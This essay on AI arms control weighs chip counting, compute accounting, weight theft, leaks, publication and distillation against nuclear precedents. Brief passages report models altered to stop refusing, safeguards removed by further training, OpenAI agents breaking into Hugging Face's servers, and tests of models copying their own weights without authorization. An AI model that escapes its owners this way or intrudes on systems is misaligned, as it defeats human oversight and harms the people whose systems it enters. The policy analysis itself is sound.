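Models do not wear out physically, but changes in the world around them can make them less dangerous. The best-documented example is software repair. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Governments and criminals collect these flaws to break into computers, and a flaw becomes much less valuable once somebody discloses it and the maker issues a patch.

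*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, measured how long such flaws last, using data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 of them and the code that exploited them. On average, a flaw remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years after its initial discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average tritium atom lasts 17.7 years, so a stock of flaws would have run down more than twice as fast as a stock of tritium.

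There are three reasons not to rely on this comparison, though it seems encouraging at first. Software flaws do not expire on a schedule, and Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted whether a flaw would last. A patch also protects only those who install it. Most importantly, their figures describe flaws that someone had already found, while a model that can search for flaws is more like the person who found them, and it can find more in new software. The data are old, and AI systems that search code for flaws may have shortened these lifetimes since.

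Defenders can also use such a model. If a company runs it on its own code and fixes the flaws it finds before attackers run the same model, the model becomes much less useful for attacking that company. This works best if the model does not change, because a fixed model can find only a limited number of flaws in a fixed piece of code. But defenders need access to the model, or to one at least as good, and a rule that restricts it to a few holders would leave many hospitals and water companies without it.

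Other dangers have no equivalent of a patch. If a model can give correct instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium, those instructions will still be correct in twenty years. Governments can stockpile vaccines or screen orders for dangerous DNA, but they need separate measures for each danger and have to keep them up for the protection to last.

### A frozen frontier keeps old models current

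That leaves obsolescence, and its speed depends on how fast new models improve. Suppose people stop using a model for serious purposes once it has fallen G points behind the best one on some scale of ability, and the best score rises by r points a year. The model's useful life is

L = G / r

If G is 10 points and the frontier advances by 10 points a year, the model lasts one year. If a treaty slows progress to 2 points a year, the model lasts five. If the treaty stops progress altogether, the model never becomes obsolete. A successful training cap therefore lengthens the life of every model it exempts.

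Battleships stayed in the front line much longer once treaties limited the building of new ones. The naval race before the First World War had made *Dreadnought* second-rate within about a decade. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers largely stopped building battleships for ten years, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the pause to the end of 1936. All eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 had entered service by 1923. The powers had also rebuilt several of the ships they kept with better engines, armour and gun controls, which the treaty partly allowed.

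Exempted models could become outdated sooner, despite a cap, for several reasons. A ceiling in FLOP limits only computation, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. If the computation needed to reach a given level fell by two-thirds every year, developers who kept to the ceiling would need a little under three years to match a model trained with 20 times as much computation. A cap that also restricted research would slow this down and keep the old models competitive for longer. States outside the agreement could also train better models, although that would be a sign that the cap was failing.

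People who favour limiting only training have a good answer to the concern that a cap keeps old models useful for longer. Without a cap, a model such as GPT-4 becomes obsolete when someone trains a far more capable one. That does not make the world safer from AI, because people usually worry most about the stronger models. Governments and companies have also had some time to study the exempted models, and a model that does not change is easier to defend against. On this view, a long life for old models is part of the purpose of a cap.

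But a longer life also gives more people time to steal the weights, buy more chips to run them on and improve them with post-training. The battleships' long service is a reassuring precedent only if those improvements turn out to be small.

A treaty could try to make up for this lack of decay. The parties might agree to cut the chip-hours they devote to listed models by 5.5% a year, which would leave three quarters after five years and half after 12.3, as with tritium. They could also let each model's licence lapse on a set date. Such a schedule would create Mark's "built-in deadline", but the parties could suspend it whenever it became inconvenient. They would also have to verify every reduction, whereas tritium decays whether or not anyone inspects it.

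## What stays countable: chips and running capacity

To get answers from a copied file of weights, someone has to load it into the memory of suitable chips, pay for the electricity and keep the chips cool. Those chips can do only so much arithmetic in a day. People who think counting can still work for AI, while accepting that nobody can count the copies, therefore usually propose to count the machines that run them.

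### How much work the chips allow

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model over 100 days. Its cluster, a group of chips wired together to work as one machine, delivers 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the cluster has about 11,600 chips. Suppose the model has a trillion weights but uses only 50 billion for each token. At two FLOP per weight, each token takes 10¹¹ FLOP.

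When training ends, the developer can switch the whole cluster to inference and produce up to

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹¹ = 10¹³ tokens a day

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so a tenth of that may be more realistic. A model that works on one task without a break at 50 tokens a second writes about 4.3 million tokens a day. The table compares the developer with a thief who has the stolen weights and 1,000 chips of the same kind.

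| | Developer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 11,600 | 1,000 |
| FLOP per day | 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²² |
| Tokens per day, at best | 10¹³ | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Tokens per day, at a tenth of that efficiency | 10¹² | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Tasks running around the clock, at a tenth | 230,000 | 20,000 |

The thief can copy the file a million times without changing any number in the last column, because the number of chips limits how much work the copies can do. Most of the copies would sit unused on drives. If each weight takes up one byte and each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, one loaded copy fills ten chips, so the thief's 1,000 chips can run at most 100 copies at once, each handling about 200 tasks at a time.

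The ceiling is still high, since twenty thousand tasks running day and night is a great deal of labour for a criminal group, even if the developer has over ten times as much. Some dangerous requests also need hardly any computation. A 10,000-token set of instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium would take 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about ten seconds on one chip at the lower efficiency. A limit on chips helps most against harms that depend on volume, such as attacking thousands of companies at once or automating a whole research laboratory, and does very little against harms that need only a single good answer.

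In this example, a cap on training would leave the developer's 11,600 chips in place. Since the developer would no longer need them to train a larger successor, all of them could run the existing model. A limit on the chips themselves would restrict both training and running models, but it would also restrict every harmless use of the same chips.

### Why chips are easier to control than files

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling computing power, which it describes as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Several of the main contributors worked at OpenAI or at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

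Computing power is detectable because large clusters are hard to hide. By one calculation, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. However, some owners could put a data centre underground, and satellite images do not show which models run inside a building.

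Computing power is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must have it or rent time on it, and whoever has it can cut the connection or the power. It is also rival in Romer's sense, since capacity used for one task is unavailable for another. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and data links.

The fourth property, concentration, reinforces the others. Very few companies can make the best chips. The Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. Sastry and colleagues rate computing power "high" on all four properties, but rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high only on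 concentration.

Chips also do fairly well against the six assumptions behind stockpile limits.

| Assumption | Do chips meet it? |
|---|---|
| An item is in one place and countable | Yes, though a chip fits in one hand and a large country may have millions |
| What a state made must be somewhere | Yes. Any chip missing from the records is broken or in somebody's possession |
| Use or decay depletes the stock | Partly. Chips fail and fall behind newer ones over several years |
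| Replacement is slow and visible | Yes, for the best chips. A new factory takes years and costs billions of dollars |
| Transfer is physical | Yes for the chip, no for its use, because a customer abroad can rent it |
| Destruction is lasting | Yes. Inspectors can watch a shredder, and no backup exists |

Chip-hours, the usual unit of computing capacity, are also useful for arms control because nobody can save them. If a chip stands idle on Monday, its owner can't use those hours on Tuesday. A state can hoard chips before an agreement starts, as well as models it has already trained, but it cannot save up unused chip-hours.

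The closest nuclear equivalent of a chip is a centrifuge. Sastry and colleagues compare training to uranium enrichment and chips to centrifuges. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge for ten years, and to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. American officials expected the deal to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year. An AI agreement could similarly limit the number of chips, but it could not limit the number of copies of a model's weights, because those copies cannot be counted.

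Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the comparison. Chips emit no radiation for a border detector to pick up. A capable model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium. And once somebody publishes a model's weights, others can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train.

### Watching a factory gate

Counting chips would have to begin where they are made, and the INF Treaty offers a precedent for monitoring factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and could still make the permitted SS-25. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

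Arms controllers call this portal monitoring. The Americans only had to establish what came out of the plant, not how the Soviets built missiles. This approach suits chipmakers, whose production methods are among their most valuable secrets. Votkinsk was an easy case in some ways. A missile in its canister is many metres long and leaves by road or rail, so inspectors could ignore anything too small to contain one.

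An AI chip is small enough to carry out in a coat pocket, so monitors at a chip factory would have to check parcels and staff as well as lorries, or count the silicon wafers at an earlier stage and reconcile them with the finished chips. The numbers are large but manageable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate that Nvidia was due to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, or about 4,000 to 5,500 a day. Sastry and colleagues add that inspectors could look for unreported output by fitting instruments to the production line and checking what the factory buys.

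Political agreement might be harder to reach. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need monitors on an island that Beijing claims. China would also have to admit monitors to its own chip factories, which it is expanding partly to escape American export controls.

After the gate, each chip would go into a register. Sellers and buyers would report every transfer, and inspectors would check a random sample against the entries. If a state had diverted 1% of a million registered chips, a check of 300 random entries would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But that 1% would be 10,000 chips, nearly as many as in the developer's cluster above. Serial numbers are more useful for chips than for weights, because copying a chip's number does not produce a second chip. Engineers might derive the number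 from tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce, though Sastry and colleagues describe this idea as preliminary.

Counting chips at a gate misses those that left before the monitors arrived. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre graphics chips in 2023, according to a study that Baker and colleagues cite. States would have to declare the chips they already hold, and other states would have to look for omissions. The INF Treaty similarly began with lists of existing missiles. But those missiles had mostly stayed with the armies that owned them, while companies have resold AI chips through dealers in many countries.

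### Accounting for chip-hours

A register records where a chip is, but not what it has been used for. To check use, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which a data centre declares its work and inspectors check that this work explains the chip-hours the centre had available. This is a version of material accounting that tracks chip-hours instead of kilograms of material.

A data centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator declares 9 million for training, 4 million for inference, and 1 million for testing, repairs and idle time, 0.4 million, or 2.8%, are unaccounted for. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, those hours could have supplied 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty allows for a training run. As with plutonium, the same percentage error can hide a larger amount at a larger site.

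The operator could also lie about the declared work, so inspectors need independent evidence of it. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the chips from outside, for example with power meters. If the chips are also doing undeclared work, the declared jobs should seem unnecessarily slow, the chips should use more electricity than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use should not match. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides have secured, and check that they get nearly the same result.

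Both methods have flaws. A cheat might construct false records that survive a partial rerun, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch this. Outside measurements have wide margins of error. Baker and colleagues think such accounting suits an agreement that can tolerate a modest share of undeclared work, and that tolerance will shrink as developers learn to do more with less computation. Even perfect accounts would show only how much inference took place, and inspectors would need other methods to judge its purpose.

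Another approach is to restrict what a group of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour limits on the data links between groups, such as giving 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. This works because training needs far more communication between chips than inference does.

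At full speed, 128 chips running the model above would produce about 1.3 million tokens a second, or about 5 megabytes. A link of 10 megabytes per second could carry that output. But in training, the groups have to share their updates to the weights. If the updates for a trillion weights take up 1 terabyte, the same link needs about 28 hours to send them once, and a run with 10,000 such exchanges would take more than 30 years.

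Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often. A thousandfold saving would reduce the 30 years to 12 days, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well researchers learn to train across slow connections. The limit also does not prevent post-training inside a group. At full speed, 128 chips deliver about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP a day and would pass the draft treaty's post-training ceiling of 10²³ FLOP in just over nine days. Limits on links work best against the largest training runs and, by design, barely restrict the running of existing models.

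### What states could verify now

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. They judge that physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. A secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks its work could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, and owners could then fit it to existing chips. The links between groups of chips would need only minor changes to existing technology. But the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would require years of research.

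Their optimism depends on governments letting inspectors into the buildings, where simple methods can replace many of the technical ones that do not exist yet. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from March 2026, likens such visits to those under the START nuclear treaties. It also suggests chips that can run models but physically cannot train them. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI cautions that a determined state might still train models on them.

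Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, reach a similar view by another route. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower protections and rewards, interviews with staff, and espionage.

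Verification that relies on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, needs relatively little preparation. Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to its Llama 3 models and Google 1,254 to Gemini. It is uncertain how many would speak up, especially in a state that punishes leaks, and a violator could restrict the work to a small, closely watched group. AI systems may also take over some of the engineering, leaving fewer people to interview.

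The technical layers are much further from use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. Hardware security has a poor record, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 weaknesses in certain security features of its own and AMD's chips. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors outside the chips avoid some of this expense, but precise measurements might require one sensor per chip.

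Research funding has been small by comparison. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for monitoring processors of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe. A further $2 million to $10 million was expected in 2025 for a wider group of chip mechanisms. A government that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, informants and its own intelligence services. Washington and Moscow began with roughly the same tools, although they were looking for much larger objects.

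### Ways around the count

Smuggling is the most obvious weakness. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

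If the middle estimate is right, the smuggled chips could equal a dozen of the clusters in the example above. That would seriously breach any ceiling, but it is somewhat less than a tenth of the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship that year, so a total that missed them would still be meaningful. These smugglers exploited a system in which sellers often lost track of a chip after the first sale. An international register would make smuggling harder, but it would have to cover the dealers and small countries that smugglers prefer to operate through.

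Renting is a more fundamental difficulty because a state can use chips without moving them. A 2024 Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A register could list the correct building and country for each of those chips and still mislead anyone trying to measure China's capacity, unless it also recorded who was using them.

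Cloud companies could fill in much of that column, since they already bill by the chip-hour. They can also cut off a customer immediately, which a centrifuge exporter cannot do after delivery. The American rules of November 2026, which extend to Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, rely on that control. Small customers are harder to notice. Sastry and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at about $5.60 an hour, so the thief in the example could have rented 1,000 for some $134,000 a day and split the order among several providers. Every country with large data centres would have to cooperate, including those that profit from lax checks on customers.

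Even an accurate count of chips becomes less informative if a smaller model can do the same work. The kind of progress that would weaken a cap on training also reduces the computation needed to run models, and developers can often compress a model for less powerful machines. If the computation per token needed for some ability fell by two-thirds a year, the thief's 1,000 chips could match the original output of the developer's 11,600 after a little over two years. Some specialised models were small from the beginning. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

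Defenders of chip limits answer that the same improvements help whoever has the most chips, so a few large owners will usually keep the strongest models and do the most work with them. This answer is strong if the danger comes from someone being ahead of everyone else, but weak if it comes from a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, that becomes easier for everyone to obtain. Baker and colleagues concede that no agreement is likely to keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up.

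Chips wear out, which makes them a better subject for arms control than weights. If 5% of working chips failed every year, 77% would still work after five years and 60% after ten, close to the rate at which tritium decays. The true rate varies with the chip and how hard the owner runs it. Large cloud companies write off servers over roughly five or six years, but mostly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. A state that stopped buying chips could keep its old ones running for longer by using some for parts. So a halt to chip production would reduce capacity slowly, over a decade or more, or faster if the parties also agreed to destroy chips on a schedule.

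### The charge that chips are the wrong thing to count

Some critics reject the whole approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) accuse Washington and Beijing of a "category error" in treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over the industry behind it. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say states really compete in chip-hours, weights, engineers and electricity, and "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings".

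According to a footnote, Claude 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the part of the paper that contains this argument after a conversation with one of the two authors, who then edited the text. That does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to judge it by the support given, and the paper gives little support for what it says about chip-hours.

Scher and Thiergart would agree about weights and about the legal brief. Counting chips does not reveal what a model is writing. But the claim that nobody can inspect or cap chip-hours seems wrong as a matter of engineering, since companies already meter and sell them. An inspector can count chips, multiply by the hours in a month and check the result against the electricity supply, with the errors described above. The limit on Iran's centrifuges also covered machines with a civilian use, so general usefulness alone doesn't rule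 out a cap. But because chips have so many uses, capping them would also slow down medical research, weather forecasting and ordinary business.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, the tools to make them and access through the cloud, including "the chips already in the wild". American officials would therefore have to find out who has the chips and who is using them, which is most of what a register would record. The smuggling and cloud cases they cite happened under one-sided export rules, without inspectors at the buyers' end, so they are good evidence that present tracking is weak but only indirect evidence of what an agreement with inspections could achieve.

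Their political objection is stronger. They expect Beijing to sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They compare this with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and failed to punish. Better meters would not solve that problem, because a state that detects hidden chips still has to decide whether to impose sanctions, abandon the agreement or do nothing. Baker and colleagues list penalties for a violation but do not claim that governments would be willing to impose them.

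The two camps disagree less about the near term than their language suggests. Scher and Thiergart accept that an international agreement may be unnecessary for a while if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and protects its weights from theft. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain could last five to ten years. They see that period as time to get further ahead, while for supporters of an agreement it is when monitors would have the fewest factories to watch. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Monitors could watch those factories only if Beijing let them in.

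## Theft, leaks and publication without a physical transfer

In October 2003 the freighter *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts from the Khan network to Libya. American and British intelligence knew about the cargo, and the ship's German owner agreed to divert the ship to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers. Libya never received the parts, and the network could not sell them to anyone else.

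Interceptions like this depend on the fifth assumption behind stockpile limits, that transfer is physical. Blocking a transmission of model weights stops only that attempt, because the sender still has the file and can try another route. If the transfer succeeds, the owner still has the weights and may not notice that someone else has them too.

Owners can take a long time to discover a theft. Between May 2022 and spring 2023 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Google discovered the copying only in late 2023, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. He took technical documents, not weights, but a thief could copy a model just as quietly. Even if the police catch a thief with the file, they can't be sure that no other copies exist.

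Companies can make it harder to steal model weights unnoticed by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that store them. At 1 megabyte per second, a 1-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to copy out, which gives staff time to detect the theft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits. They help catch thieves somewhat as radiation detectors at a border help catch smugglers, but they do little against an employee whose job includes moving the weights.

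### Four ways a model can spread

| Route | Who decides | What leaves the owner | Effect on a closed list of holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | An intruder or a dishonest employee, in secret | A copy of the weights | The list has an extra holder whom the parties may not know about |
| Leak | Someone with permitted access who passes the weights on | A copy of the weights | If the copy goes online, anyone can become a holder |
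| Publication | The owner | A copy of the weights | The list no longer matters for that model |
| Distillation | A customer who trains another model on the answers | Only the answers | The list is intact, but a similar model exists outside it |

Publication is the easiest of these for a treaty to prohibit, because it happens in the open and the other parties know whom to blame. Theft is much harder. Suppose the United States and China agree that only they may hold a certain model, and it turns up in a third country. If the treaty blames a party for every loss, governments have a good reason to hide thefts, but if it excuses victims, a government can give the weights to an ally and claim that hackers took them. Inspectors would find the original in place whether the copy was stolen or given away. Drafters would probably have to judge a party by how well it guarded the weights and how quickly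 it reported the loss.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later somebody posted a link to them on the anonymous message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

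Within three weeks, outsiders were building on a model that Meta had meant for approved researchers. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, which they had made by retraining the same small model on 52,000 instructions and answers produced with an OpenAI model. They put the total cost at under $600.

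Meta restricted LLaMA's weights to a list of approved users, but a single person with access was enough to make the list irrelevant. The leak is much better evidence of this weakness in closed lists than of how much harm a more powerful model would do, because LLaMA was not particularly dangerous.

Customers can also leak models. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Mistral said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner identify the leaker. Watermarking may deter some people from leaking a model, but it does not recover one that has already leaked.

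### Published models

Meta published the weights of its next version, Llama 2, in July 2023, and many companies now do the same with some of their models. They include OpenAI, Google and, above all, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published, and users can get round its built-in safeguards with further training.

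How much publishing weights matters to an agreement depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months on an index that combines many tests. These figures may understate the gap, since developers can tune a model to score well on popular tests, and companies use their best closed models internally before releasing them.

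The most recent evidence, a company's account of its own product, also suggests a small but real gap. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI overall but did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Suppose the strongest open models are three months behind the strongest closed ones. If states stop only the leading developers from training stronger models, the open models could catch up in about three months. If states stop everyone, the gap remains, but the published models are still available to every state and criminal group with enough chips. In that case, a closed list can restrict only the abilities that the strongest closed model has and the strongest open one lacks.

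Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that nuclear-style verification is no longer enough to address the risk that AI will help people build weapons of mass destruction. When someone runs a model on their own hardware, no company can detect misuse, enforce refusals or check what the model is for. They attribute this to cheap, downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, but they overstate how easy these are to run. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a server that is costly, though still easier to buy than a reactor. The versions that fit on a laptop are much weaker.

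They propose instead that governments treat the danger as economists treat pollution, by taxing a model according to how much it could contribute to such weapons. The tax would give developers a reason to add safeguards or keep the riskiest models private. Responsible developers would also get tax credits and easier trade in chips. These incentives apply before publication, when the developer still has a choice. They would do nothing about a model that is already out, and a government that wanted its companies to publish could decline to collect the tax.

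Some people doubt that publication is bad on balance. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights, arguing partly that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. In a recent example, investigators at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had turned to open-weight models after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, because the safeguards on closed models wrongly classified their work as an attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter that he thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop.

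Modified versions are easy to find. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. Many are probably variants of the same few models, but a user needs only one altered copy, and the developer will not see what they do with it.

The companies' argument is weaker for biological weapons, which have no equivalent of a software patch. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories' decisions about whether and how to release models directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

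### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and post-trains its own model to predict them. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and DeepSeek made the small versions of R1 this way.

Distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month. Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations because the evidence is in the companies' own logs, and the accusers compete with the accused.

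But the numbers show why distillation is awkward for a treaty. If each of 16 million exchanges contains 1,000 tokens of answer, the total is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ tokens. At about four bytes per token this is 64 gigabytes of text, a sixteenth of the size of a 1-terabyte model. At $25 per million tokens it would cost $400,000. One pass of training on it, for a model that uses 50 billion of its weights per token, takes

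6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) = 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty requires reports only on training runs above 10²² FLOP, so this run would be too small to report. No weights would cross a border either, and the owner would have been paid for the answers.

Distillation, however, will usually narrow the gap between an imitator's model and the original without closing it. The imitator needs a good model to start with, and pretraining that model takes far more computation than the distillation, so a cap on training can still cover that step. A few million answers also capture only some of what the original can do. Companies can block accounts that seem to be collecting answers systematically, and they can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, because that reasoning is especially useful to an imitator. A treaty that froze the leading model would, however, give imitators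 more time to catch up.

Imitation of AI models has also led to a trade dispute. Tech Policy Press reports that some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, which set off an industry campaign against such restrictions.

### What a duty of custody would demand

A closed list depends on its holders' security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND tried to define how strong that security should be. They described five levels, each meant to stop most attacks by a certain kind of attacker.

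| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
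| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable services | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. For level 3, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls, adapted from an American government standard, to protect against 31 kinds of attack that its researchers consider highly feasible. They think a company could phase in the controls over six to twelve months.

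Level 3 would be a reasonable minimum for a treaty that aims to keep weights away from criminals and terrorists. It would not be enough to keep them from a hostile state, and hostile states would want the strongest models. A treaty with a closed list of two countries would therefore need something like level 5 to keep out the next most capable countries, and at present neither party could honestly promise that.

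The higher security levels also make other parts of an agreement harder. A company protects its weights by keeping them in a few buildings, admitting few people and recording everything they do. Verification works better with foreign inspectors in those buildings and plenty of staff who might report a violation. Some of this conflict is avoidable, because inspectors can count chips without access to the weights. But a holder that serves customers around the world has to load the weights onto machines in many places and guard each site.

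A model might eventually copy its own weights to other computers without authorization. In tests of the skills this would require, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

International law already has something close to a duty of custody. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists, and to secure related materials. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that the resolution covers AI that could help terrorists get such weapons. Governments would then not need to negotiate a new treaty, but under the resolution each state decides what counts as "appropriate effective" measures. RAND's list of controls is far more specific.

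### Earlier attempts to control information

States tried to control information long before model weights existed, with mixed success. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of the more successful attempts. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear states make them. No inspectors check this, because the IAEA mainly inspects the other members. Yet none of the five is known to have given away a finished weapon since joining.

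The nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to transfer nuclear weapons mainly because giving them away would make those states less powerful. The clearest leaks came from states outside the treaty. Western officials believe that China gave a bomb design to Pakistan, which has never joined, in the early 1980s, about a decade before China itself joined. Chinese documents later turned up in Libya. AI companies have different incentives, since publishing a model can attract customers and engineers. A similar ban on transfers might therefore hold for a government's most secret models but meet strong resistance for commercial ones.

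The word "control" in Article I is also useful. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose pilots train to drop them. American troops guard the bombs, and the United States argues that it has transferred nothing, though Russia and others disagree. A company that lets foreigners use a model on its own servers can similarly argue that it has not transferred the model.

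Export controls on technical data work against people the government can identify. American law treats showing a controlled blueprint to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. In 2008 a Tennessee jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired professor, partly because he had let Chinese and Iranian students work with data from an Air Force drone project. Most people who hold such data work for contractors that need the government's business, so they have good reason to obey. But the rules cannot stop a foreign hacker. According to press reports in 2009, intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter.

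Controls on digital files are ineffective after publication. In 2013 Cody Wilson's group Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies remained on file-sharing sites.

The attempt to control encryption failed most thoroughly. For much of the 1990s American companies needed a licence to export software with strong encryption, so they often sold foreigners a weaker version with 40-bit keys. There are only about a trillion such keys, and in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, found the right one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad after its release in 1991. Customs officials investigated him for three years, then dropped the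 case. The program could legally be exported as a printed book, which volunteers abroad later scanned.

By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government lifted most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000. The controls had hurt American companies without keeping strong encryption from anyone who wanted it.

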